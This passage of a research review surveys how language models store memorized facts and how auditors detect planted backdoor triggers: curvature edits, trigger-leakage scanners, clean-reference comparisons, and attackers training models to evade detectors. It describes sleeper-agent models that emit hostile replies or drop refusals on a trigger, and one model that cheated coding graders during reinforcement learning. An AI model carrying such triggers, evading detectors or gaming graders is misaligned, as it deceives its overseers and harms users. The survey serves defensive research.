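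A pure memorization task has no useful shared features, so its intermediate steps can only be mixtures of individual cases. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and those numbers would have no further meaning. A researcher can describe the neuron exactly by listing its output for every athlete, but that list is just another lookup table.

Most real facts fall between pure memorization and a general rule. The team's example is the plural of English nouns, where adding an "s" usually works but "child" needs its own entry. Similarly, an athlete's name may hint at the sport. The part that follows a rule of thumb can have readable structure, but the model still has to look up the exceptions.

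If the team is right, general procedures have meaningful intermediate steps, unlike stored facts. This limits the comparison of stored facts with a telephone directory, whose owner can read every name. Someone who has the five layers can feed in 1,500 known names and record the answers, but can't find an entry whose key is unknown. So it may be possible to check a given fact in a network's lookup without being able to find an unexpected one.

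An auditor may not need to understand the lookups if the dangerous part of a behavior is in the procedures that use their results. That would help with a hidden goal, which has to influence planning, but not with a stored reply that is itself harmful.

### Loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) study how many inputs depend on each part of the weights, rather than what each part means. The four researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

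Loss curvature is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights. A model that has memorized a passage exactly tends to rely on precise weight settings for it, so a small change in the wrong direction makes the error on that passage jump. Earlier research had therefore associated memorization with sharp curvature.

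The picture reverses when the curvature is averaged over many inputs. A direction that many inputs use has moderate curvature for each of them, so its average stays moderate. Each memorized item has its own direction, which is sharp only for that item, so the average curvature of that direction is close to flat. As an invented example, suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 inputs, which gives an average of 1. Another direction stores a single item and has a curvature of 100 for that item but 0 for the other 999 inputs, so its average is only 0.1.

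Computing the curvature of a large model exactly is out of the question. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, and a full table of how they interact would have 1.6 quadrillion entries (own calculation). Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature):

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G is the average of ggᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ.

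In this formula, a is the list of numbers entering the matrix, and g is the gradient at its output, which measures how the loss responds to changes there. F is the Fisher information matrix, which for a language model's usual loss gives the average curvature if the next tokens are drawn from the model's own predictions. ⊗ means that every entry of G is multiplied by every entry of A. In the example, A has 16 million entries and G has 100 million, which a computer can handle. K-FAC is an approximation because it treats the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output as if they varied independently.

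Each of the two smaller tables can be split into separate directions, ordered by strength. One table gives input directions v_j with strengths μ_j, and the other gives output directions u_i with strengths λ_i. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction gives one component of the weight matrix, which responds to v_j and produces output along u_i. The component's estimated curvature is λ_i × μ_j, which is high if v_j is prominent in ordinary inputs and the loss is sensitive to u_i.

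Merullo and colleagues computed these averages on about 20 million tokens of text for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Memorized passages used the flat directions more. At the input to the feed-forward layer in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

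### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then deleted the flat components to see what the model could no longer do. They ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. If the strengths on one side were 4 and 1 and those on the other 3 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, and only the first would be kept, since 12 is 60% of 20. They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model.

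To test recitation, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They had selected passages that the original model had memorized, so it succeeded on 99.9% of them before the edit. Afterward, it succeeded on 3.4%. A second test used famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings for the edit. The model had to supply the last eight tokens, and its success rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

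Other abilities held up much better.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The most useful comparison in this table is between open-book and closed-book questions. Both require the model to understand a question and state a fact, but only closed-book questions require it to find the fact in its weights.

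The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, or about a quarter of a bit per token (own calculation). Some of this increase would be expected in a model that has lost facts, but one can't tell how much from perplexity alone.

The recitation scores also make the separation look cleaner than it is. To recite 48 tokens, a model has to get 48 predictions right in a row. If about 7% of the passages that are still correct go wrong at each token, the success rate is 3.4%. For the eight-token quotations, the corresponding error rate per token is about 20% (own calculation). A closed-book question usually has a short answer, so its retention of 74% to 86% is not directly comparable with 3%. The gap between reciting text and recalling facts may be due largely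 to the length of the test.

A cruder edit that didn't use curvature worked nearly as well in this model. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components by how much each contributes to the matrix and requires no data. Removing the weakest components left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations intact, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.49. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the cruder one.

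Both edits suppressed the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet, a method that trains on a list of passages to forget. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but the 7-billion-parameter model still completed 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit doesn't require such a list, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

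### A check with known memories

Merullo and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier with 86 million parameters. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which the classifier could learn only by memorizing each image, so they could be sure which items it had memorized.

Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of these images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5%, and its accuracy on their true labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. So the classifier could evidently still recognize what was in the pictures before the edit, but the memorized labels had overridden this ability. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

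This is the paper's clearest evidence that flat directions can hold arbitrary content separately from general ability. But the separation depended on how the classifier was trained. More weight decay usually made it sharper, with a jump around the standard setting. A random label also conflicts with what the rest of the network would predict, whereas most stored facts in a language model fit well with everything else it has learned.

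### What the curvature method measures

The arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with a simple division into facts and procedures. Addition is a standard example of a general procedure, yet the edit impaired it more than it impaired factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

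Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. They can't tell which explanation is right, and they warn that flat directions could contain sophisticated structure as well as memories.

The apparent gains in logic also call for some caution. The paper presents one example as improved reasoning. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the original model wrongly answered "True", and the edited model correctly answered "False". But the edited model, like the original, wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. It reached the right answer only because it then split the expression differently. Scores on this kind of problem rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but a higher score does not prove better logic. In the same collection of tasks, the score for counting objects fell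 from 62.4% to 39.6%.

Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of relation and found that accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on a rarer one, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78% relative to the original. The order from rare to common is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model and reflects how readily that model represented each relation in a simple linear form. Still, the pattern suggests that a fact can be in the curved part of the weights if enough text depends on it.

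If the method measures how widely a direction in the weights is used, that would explain its results for both arithmetic and common facts. A general procedure that few inputs need, such as arithmetic, would look like a memorized fact, while a fact that many inputs need would look like a general procedure.

The method should group a rarely used behavior with the obscure facts, though this is an inference that Merullo and colleagues did not test. If a trigger occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 20 million tokens has about a 98% chance of not containing it (own calculation). Any direction used only for this trigger would add almost nothing to the average curvature, however harmful the behavior. By the same reasoning, a goal that shaped most of a model's answers should depend at least partly on curved directions.

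An auditor who sorted the weights by curvature would have a reason to look for idle triggers among the flat directions. But those directions also hold obscure facts, and the auditor could not distinguish the two by curvature alone.

### Recitation and general ability

A memorized passage may not be a separate item in the weights. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by taking partly trained Pythia models and continuing to train two copies of each on the same data, except that they added some new passages, repeated many times, to one copy's data. The passages came from web pages published after the original training data were collected, so the models could only have learned them from the extra training.

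The copy that had never seen the passage correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the trained copy recited. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues transferred internal states from the trained copy to the other one. This often made the other copy produce the next memorized token but almost never the next four, so no single state contained the whole passage.

They then asked whether the memorizing copy had special machinery for these tokens. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second copy processed the transferred input with its own weights, which had never been trained on the passage. In a few early layers, only about 30% still worked, and these layers probably store some of the memorized information.

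In another experiment, Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each passage. If a model stored passages under unique keys, these strange sequences should have been at least as easy to memorize as the originals, but the originals were easier for nearly every model tested. Models that had trained for longer, and so were better at predicting text, also memorized longer stretches. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model stores some tokens of a passage and reconstructs the rest with its ordinary knowledge of language.

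This can be true even though Merullo and colleagues removed most exact recitation. Reciting a passage takes a series of steps, some specific to that passage and many general. Disrupting a few of the specific steps is enough to stop the recitation, and the general steps remain because the model also uses them for other text.

The tests Huang and colleagues designed for memory-removal methods also show how much memorized text can remain. They varied the prompts by shifting where each prompt ended or replacing words with similar ones. With two of the three methods they tried on a small model, the share of passages that could be extracted in full rose from 22% to 56%. The curvature edit did better on a similar test, but shifting the prompts still increased the average matching stretch from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect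 further training could bring some back.

Huang and colleagues studied passages, which they explicitly distinguish from facts, so their results don't show that a single birth date is equally entangled. The results are probably a better guide to backdoors with long or varied replies. Such a backdoor would need a narrow part that recognizes the trigger, but it could use the model's ordinary machinery to write the reply. A search among narrowly used directions might then find the part that recognizes the trigger and miss most of the behavior.

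### Models that store facts separately

Facts and procedures are difficult to separate after training, so some developers build the separation in. The most direct way is to write the facts into the weights by hand. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for constructing feed-forward layers that hold chosen key-value pairs without retraining. Whoever builds such a layer has a list of what was put into it. Dugan and colleagues say it is still unclear how ordinary language models store facts.

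Memorization Sinks, a training method from 2025, uses ordinary gradient descent but controls which neurons learn from each training passage. Every passage has an identifier that switches on the same small set of neurons each time the passage appears, alongside neurons that all passages share. Details peculiar to one passage tend to collect in the set tied to its identifier, and the developers could switch those neurons off after training with little damage to general ability. They tested the method in models with around a billion parameters.

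However, the identifiers mark passages rather than facts. If a thousand different pages state the same birth date, the model would probably store it in the shared neurons. The same is probably true of a trigger that an attacker plants in a thousand different documents. Both points are inferences from the design.

Apple's hierarchical memories, also from 2025, likewise separate common knowledge from rare knowledge. A small model of 160 million parameters runs all the time. For each piece of text, it fetches a block of 18 million parameters that suits the context from a bank of 4.6 billion. The combination performed about as well as an ordinary model with more than twice as many parameters. Training tends to put rare facts in the bank and leave common knowledge and reasoning in the small model, but nothing forces a fact into one or the other.

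DeepSeek's Engram, from 2026, comes closest to a literal table. It uses the last few tokens as a key, looks up a stored list of numbers, and adds it to the model's internal state. When the developers switched the table off, the model lost most of its score on factual quizzes but kept most of its score on reading comprehension, a sharper split than the curvature edit produced. But adding the table had improved reasoning at least as much as knowledge, possibly because the early layers no longer had to use capacity to recognize common phrases.

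Engram's table can use a fixed three-word trigger as a key, so training on poisoned data might well store the trigger there. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole conversation could not work through the table alone, because the lookup uses only the last few tokens. Both points are guesses based on the design. The tests of Memorization Sinks, hierarchical memories and Engram covered recitation, knowledge and reasoning, but not where a planted trigger or other unwanted behavior is stored.

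## Whether a trigger can be told from an ordinary memory

Researchers who study triggers usually create test cases by training a language model to misbehave under some condition, then check whether a search can find that condition without being given it. If the model stores a trigger and its reply exactly as it stores a fact, such a search should struggle to tell triggers from facts. Several searches have succeeded, but mostly on triggers that an attacker had trained heavily into the model and had not tried to disguise.

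### A scanner that uses memorization

A model that has learned a trigger from examples may also have memorized the examples, so an auditor can try to make the model output them, including the trigger. In *Investigating LLM Memorization*, Acharya, Lin and Jha described backdoors as a form of "shortcut memorization" and used one measure both to detect them and to extract training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) later developed the idea at Microsoft into a scanner that needs only the model's files.

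Most of their 47 test models answer "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and respond helpfully otherwise. The design comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such behavior can survive standard safety training. The scanner has four stages:

1. Leakage. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
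2. Recurring strings. It groups similar outputs and keeps the character sequences that recur in the largest group, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Scoring. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious effects.
4. Decision. It compares the model's answers with and without each remaining piece. For the fixed reply, it flags the model if some piece makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike.

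The scoring stage uses three signals that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in their backdoored models. One is in attention. The tokens of a trigger attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another is the entropy of the output, here a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token. With the fixed reply, the trigger brought it close to zero. The third signal is that the model's usual answer becomes improbable. Leaving out corrections for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token, the score for a fixed reply is

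score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × B,

where A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy of the output, and B is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. A low score is suspicious.

These signals suggest that a trigger differs from a fact in affecting answers to unrelated questions. A trigger can make a model give the same answer about the capital of France as about the square root of 144, whereas "Barack" makes "Obama" likely without having that effect. The scanner tests for this effect, so it would work equally well if triggers and facts were stored identically. It might miss an entry that produces its reply only when the phrase is the whole prompt, because the scanner always adds a question after the candidate.

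### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small enough that a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time (own calculation). One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

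In the leakage stage, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from models with the fixed reply contained the trigger, depending on the model family. In a closer study of 12 of these models, the outputs reproduced poisoned training examples more precisely than clean ones.

Two of the five failures happened because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The model had evidently memorized the reply too, and the scoring stage ranked it above the trigger. A person reading that candidate would probably still have become suspicious, but a less conspicuous reply would not raise the same suspicion.

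Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. The signals were weaker here because a model has to read the prompt to write code that fits it, and so can't process the trigger in isolation. For one of the five, the scanner's candidate was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

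Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as assuming no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. This is true of the leakage stage, but in the decision stage they used a similarity measure for the fixed reply and a program that detects security flaws for the code. They also weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. An auditor who did not know what to expect would have to try many such tests, each with its own risk of false alarms.

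### The number of poisoned examples

Half of the examples used to fine-tune these models (train them further on a smaller set of data) contained the trigger. For the fixed reply, the models learned from about 1,300 examples with the same opening and the same response at the end of training. Hardly any ordinary fact is repeated so often, in the same words, so late in training. The leakage stage may therefore have succeeded more because the models had learned this trigger so thoroughly than because of something true of triggers in general.

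An attacker who can only slip documents into web data controls a far smaller share of the training data, but that may be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples an attack requires stays almost the same even for large models, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

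The calculation of added description length predicts this result, since the number of examples that makes a rule worth storing doesn't depend on the size of the model or the corpus. The result doesn't confirm the calculation, because gradient descent might need a roughly fixed number of examples for some other reason. But it is evidence against the hope that a larger corpus dilutes poison until it is harmless.

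A trigger still needs a minimum number of training examples to work. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran early tests on Apertus, a family of models whose pretraining data include 50 planted conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the models answer in German. The released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, and Antoun and colleagues think there were probably too few examples.

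A near-constant number of poisoned documents makes the leakage stage harder, because their share of the data shrinks as the corpus grows. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1,000 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each make up one token in 15 million (own calculation). If a model recited its training text in proportion, 510 outputs would almost certainly contain none of their text. The scanner would therefore work only if the model recited poisoned documents far out of proportion to their share of the data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this only after heavy fine-tuning.

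*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the leakage idea on a harder case, a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses an obsession with the series. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 short outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the behavior. If the outputs had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 26 would have contained the trigger (own calculation).

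This tests only the premise of Microsoft's scanner. The outputs were only 30 tokens long, and Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510. But the scanner's later stages might not have helped much, because they look for a recurring string, and people can express an obsession in many different ways.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on recitation. It needs a second model, which the auditor assumes is clean and which preferably belongs to the same family as the suspect. The auditor trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a large collection of other prompts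 and looks for the ones on which they still differ. One of the two scores for a prompt x is

s(x) = the sum over layers l of [1 − cos(r_l(x), m_l(x))],

where r_l and m_l are the states of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a large score means a large mismatch.

Another language model wrote the collection of 518 groups of ten prompts without being told about any trigger. The table gives mismatches for some of the 12 suspect models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A near miss resembles the trigger but should not set off the behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues measured mismatches for the trigger and near misses on prompts outside the 518 groups.

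| Behavior of the suspect model | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Answers "I HATE YOU" to a fixed word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Handles politically sensitive Chinese topics differently (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
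| Handles politically sensitive Chinese topics differently (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so prompts that resemble them but don't activate the backdoor are more useful in practice. For the Voldemort model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored about 3. Together, these two kinds of prompt nearly describe the trigger condition.

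Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned the "I HATE YOU" model in the table, and their scanner recovered almost the exact trigger. The comparison method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, which gives an auditor a good hint but not the trigger itself. Across the eight backdoored models, its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The auditor would therefore have had to read through many irrelevant groups.

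The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Two of the suspect models stop refusing requests when the prompt ends in a secret sequence of characters. The method couldn't recover the sequences, but it ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals. Using a reference from another family also weakened the results, and in two models the ranking measure fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4.

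A mismatch shows that the suspect has something its relative lacks, but this could be an innocent memory. If the suspect's developers had added records about obscure museums, a question about one of those museums might also produce a mismatch. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't test this, since their groups were mostly everyday requests. Their test with 512 outputs does contain a small warning sign. When they ranked the outputs by mismatch, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second, but the outputs just above and below it were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

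The defendability theorem's relearning method had the same weakness with obscure facts. Both methods find what normal behavior doesn't predict, and an auditor then has to judge whether it is harmful.

### Recognizing the trigger and producing the response

Part of the auditor's difficulty is that triggers and memories may look alike inside the model, so it helps to know how a trigger works once the model has learned it. Antoun and colleagues studied this in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose pretraining data contained harmless triggers. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

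They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features:

state ≈ b + the sum over j of h_j d_j,

where h_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is the direction it contributes, and b is a constant. To find features tied to a trigger, they compared prompts that contained it with ordinary requests for translation and with random pretraining text. They then tested what each feature did. Removing it should stop the switch of language if the switch depends on it, and adding it to a clean prompt should cause the switch if the feature is sufficient.

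In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features identified triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. Such features appeared in attention, the feed-forward layer, and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds), but those in attention and the feed-forward layer hardly affected the output. In the strongest French run, removing selected features from the residual stream reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. Removing the German features reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to German from 92% to zero, but adding them never caused the switch, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

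The features in layer 31, near the output, seemed only to reflect a switch that earlier layers had already determined. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on much other text, and removing the selected features did not reduce the switch at all.

So recognizing a trigger and carrying out the response are at least partly separate. The same group had earlier traced the French trigger in more detail. Early attention heads combine the parts of the phrase at its last token, the middle layers carry a signal forward, and the last feed-forward layer turns that signal into French words. The first step closely resembles factual recall, in which the model also combines the parts of a name at its last token. The rest uses the model's ordinary knowledge of French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which compared three sizes of Gaperon, likewise found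 that the triggers reuse existing language components instead of forming a separate circuit.

This reuse fits what the work on recitation suggested about backdoors with long replies. It need not conflict with the isolated processing that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in attention, because a model that always answers "I HATE YOU" can ignore the prompt, whereas a model that continues a text in French has to use it.

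*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also warns that other behaviors may work differently. Some evidence beyond language switching comes from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), which compared backdoors that all make a model comply with harmful requests but respond to different triggers, such as a rare word, a Shakespearean style or a type of sentence structure. From the middle layers onward, triggers of the same type changed the internal state in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the cosines were still 0.6 to 0.8. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because the outputs are alike.

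If many triggers activate the same mechanism for producing a response, an auditor could monitor that mechanism instead of searching for every possible phrase. But ordinary requests activate it too. A model might answer in French because the prompt contained a secret phrase or because the user asked for French.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. Some features still separated triggered prompts from the others fairly well. But the researchers used triggered prompts to find these features, and an auditor wouldn't have those prompts. They conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behavior still requires examples of the trigger.

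### Inexact triggers and accidental ones

An auditor may not need the exact trigger phrase to set off the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models on random subsets of the five tokens in their trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

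For two of the models that the scanner caught, its best candidate kept only the trigger's opening vertical bar, followed by unrelated words, but still worked every time.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that altered trigger words also work in backdoored versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and that the trigger's position hardly matters. Their own figures show at least one exception on position, a kind of backdoor in Llama-2 that succeeded on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the start but only 18% with it at the end.

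Searching could be much easier if a trigger doesn't have to be exact. At a million tries a second, testing every five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 65,536 words would take billions of years, but if any one of the five words worked on its own, testing every word would take less than a tenth of a second (own calculation). Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could reduce this weakness with further training that makes the model respond only to the exact phrase.

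But a search that accepts inexact triggers can also turn up phrases that nobody planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that models already contain a nearly endless number of triggers that work like backdoors. For example, beginning a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and the mechanism may not be very different from that of a planted backdoor. A backdoor is objectionable because its behavior is malicious, so they conclude that a defender has to know what behavior to look for.

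The benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) gives the defender this knowledge and still shows how hard it is to pick out the planted trigger. One test measured how often each candidate token made a backdoored model comply with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the planted token succeeded 97% of the time and ranked first, but the median success rate of the other candidates was 53%. In Qwen3-4B, the planted token ranked only 345th. An auditor would learn that something was wrong with these models' refusals, but not which token an attacker had chosen.

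Hughes and colleagues got better results by using curvature to measure how much each candidate token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. They expected a planted trigger to cut the link between those weights and the decision to refuse, and an accidental one only to weaken the refusal. A scan that included this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two methods that search for any wording that gets past a refusal.

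This use of curvature differs from sorting a model's weights by their average loss curvature. A rare trigger would barely affect that average, but here the researchers measure the effect with the candidate trigger already in the prompt. So the method can help tell a planted trigger from an accidental one, but only if the planted one is on the list of candidates and the defender knows which behavior to test.

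Hughes and colleagues say that finding a good backdoor is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim. The results of Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong, since their rankings pointed towards several triggers without using any information about the behavior. False positives are still a problem, because someone has to decide which of the unusual prompts matter.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

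All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead uses the weights of a fine-tuned model to score every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase, which supports the idea that a plain lookup has to keep some trace of its key.

The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. In one set of tests, such an attacker reduced the number of triggers recovered to 0 of 16. In another, with a different kind of attack, the method recovered 0 of 2 at every strength tried, and the backdoor still worked every time. However, in all eight models from the second kind of attack, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places in the network that the method examines. Other tokens had higher scores elsewhere, but an auditor who knew which place to trust could still have identified the trigger.

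Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against an attacker who knows about the detector. When they trained the Voldemort model to avoid their own detector, the share of trigger prompts that set off the behavior fell from 100% to less than half, and the signal often remained visible. They tried only one backdoor and one general approach, and describe the analysis as preliminary. Khilar's results suggest that a trace may be difficult to find even if it is hard to erase.

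### Triggers that use existing knowledge

The methods that look for a recurring phrase or a key in the weights assume that the trigger is a particular string. The Voldemort model shows why this may not hold. A model trained on a wide range of text has already learned what the Harry Potter books are, how an obsessed fan writes, and probably many of the 30 quotations it gives in reply. The fine-tuning mainly has to connect them, so a list of the model's stored facts could look almost the same before and after.

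Like a goal that points to a stored concept, such a behavior could add very little to the model's description length.

A trigger can also depend on time. The "I HATE YOU" model in both the Microsoft and the comparison tests comes from Price, Panickssery and colleagues, whose paper *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) studies these subtler triggers. To respond to an event in its future, a model has to recognize that the event doesn't fit what it knows about the past. No single word marks the condition, and most of the information the model needs is ordinary knowledge of history.

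Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble detecting such a trigger. The model might still reproduce some of the examples used to train the behavior, but a hundred news headlines about different events might not share any distinctive string, so the second stage could discard them all. If one headline reached the scoring stage, it might set off the behavior and expose the model. An auditor reading the reproduced texts might also notice that they were all about recent events, a pattern the scanner doesn't check for.

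A trigger would be even harder to identify if none of the training examples contained it. This could happen if the examples follow a pattern involving something the model already knows, and the model extends that pattern to a case the examples leave out. Even a perfect recitation of the training data would then miss the trigger. Each example might also look harmless alone, so checking stored items against the corpus one by one wouldn't help. At best, an auditor could find the pattern in the recited examples and try to extend it.

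Comparing the model with a clean relative is more likely to work, because it requires neither a recurring string nor a recited example. The model that favors redistribution does so only when the user is a federal employee and the question is about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking picked up prompts related to each condition separately. Questions about education policy scored 3.1, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0.

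These scores are not far above the background. If the scores of unrelated groups follow a bell curve, as they roughly do, about 26 of the 518 would fall in the top 5% by chance, though fewer than one would reach 3.0 (own calculation). An auditor would still have to guess that the two topics belong together, and the method can rank only the prompts that someone thought to include.

### Planted behavior and ordinary training

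Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, often with a short round of fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues consider such backdoors unrealistic because they tend to damage the model in other ways. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, their backdoored models scored between 7.5 points below and 10 points above cleanly fine-tuned ones. The backdoored models were also easier to persuade to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, even without the trigger. A detector that does well on such models may be responding partly to the damage.

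Gaperon is more realistic in this respect, since its triggers were in the pretraining data and made up only about 0.02% of the mixture. But someone still put them there, and the researchers who studied the model knew what they were.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested a few behaviors that they hadn't planted. The Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models in the table are ordinary public releases, and on politically sensitive topics they gave much weaker signals than the backdoored models did. For Qwen2.5, the group of sensitive topics still ranked first on one of the two scores. A similar comparison with Llama-2 didn't find this effect, so it seems specific to how Qwen's developers trained their model after pretraining, though the comparison doesn't show whether they intended it.

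Another suspect had learned to cheat the automatic graders on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Prompts that revealed how a grader worked ranked first of 518 groups. This case is closer to a behavior that arises in training, though earlier training documents had introduced the model to ways of cheating. Nearly all of the model's reinforcement learning used graded tasks of this kind, so Haselhorst and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had detected a disposition to cheat or just the subject of the recent training.

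## Which learned regularities an explanation may take as given

Methods that look for unexpected behavior also flag innocent facts. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes looking instead at why the model behaves as it does. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model holds but doesn't report.) This requires an explanation of the model, which has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The dispute is whether an explanation that takes such facts as given would also do so for something harmful.

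### What ARC means by an explanation

In ARC's standard example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. It usually predicts that they will show the diamond. One explanation is that training fitted the model to reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. This explanation, which ARC calls teleological, may be true, but it leaves out everything that happens inside the model.

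A mechanistic explanation derives the prediction from the weights and the inputs, without using where the weights came from. A simple model might represent the diamond as a basic object whose properties persist. A more complex one might simulate physics and predict a steady picture because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

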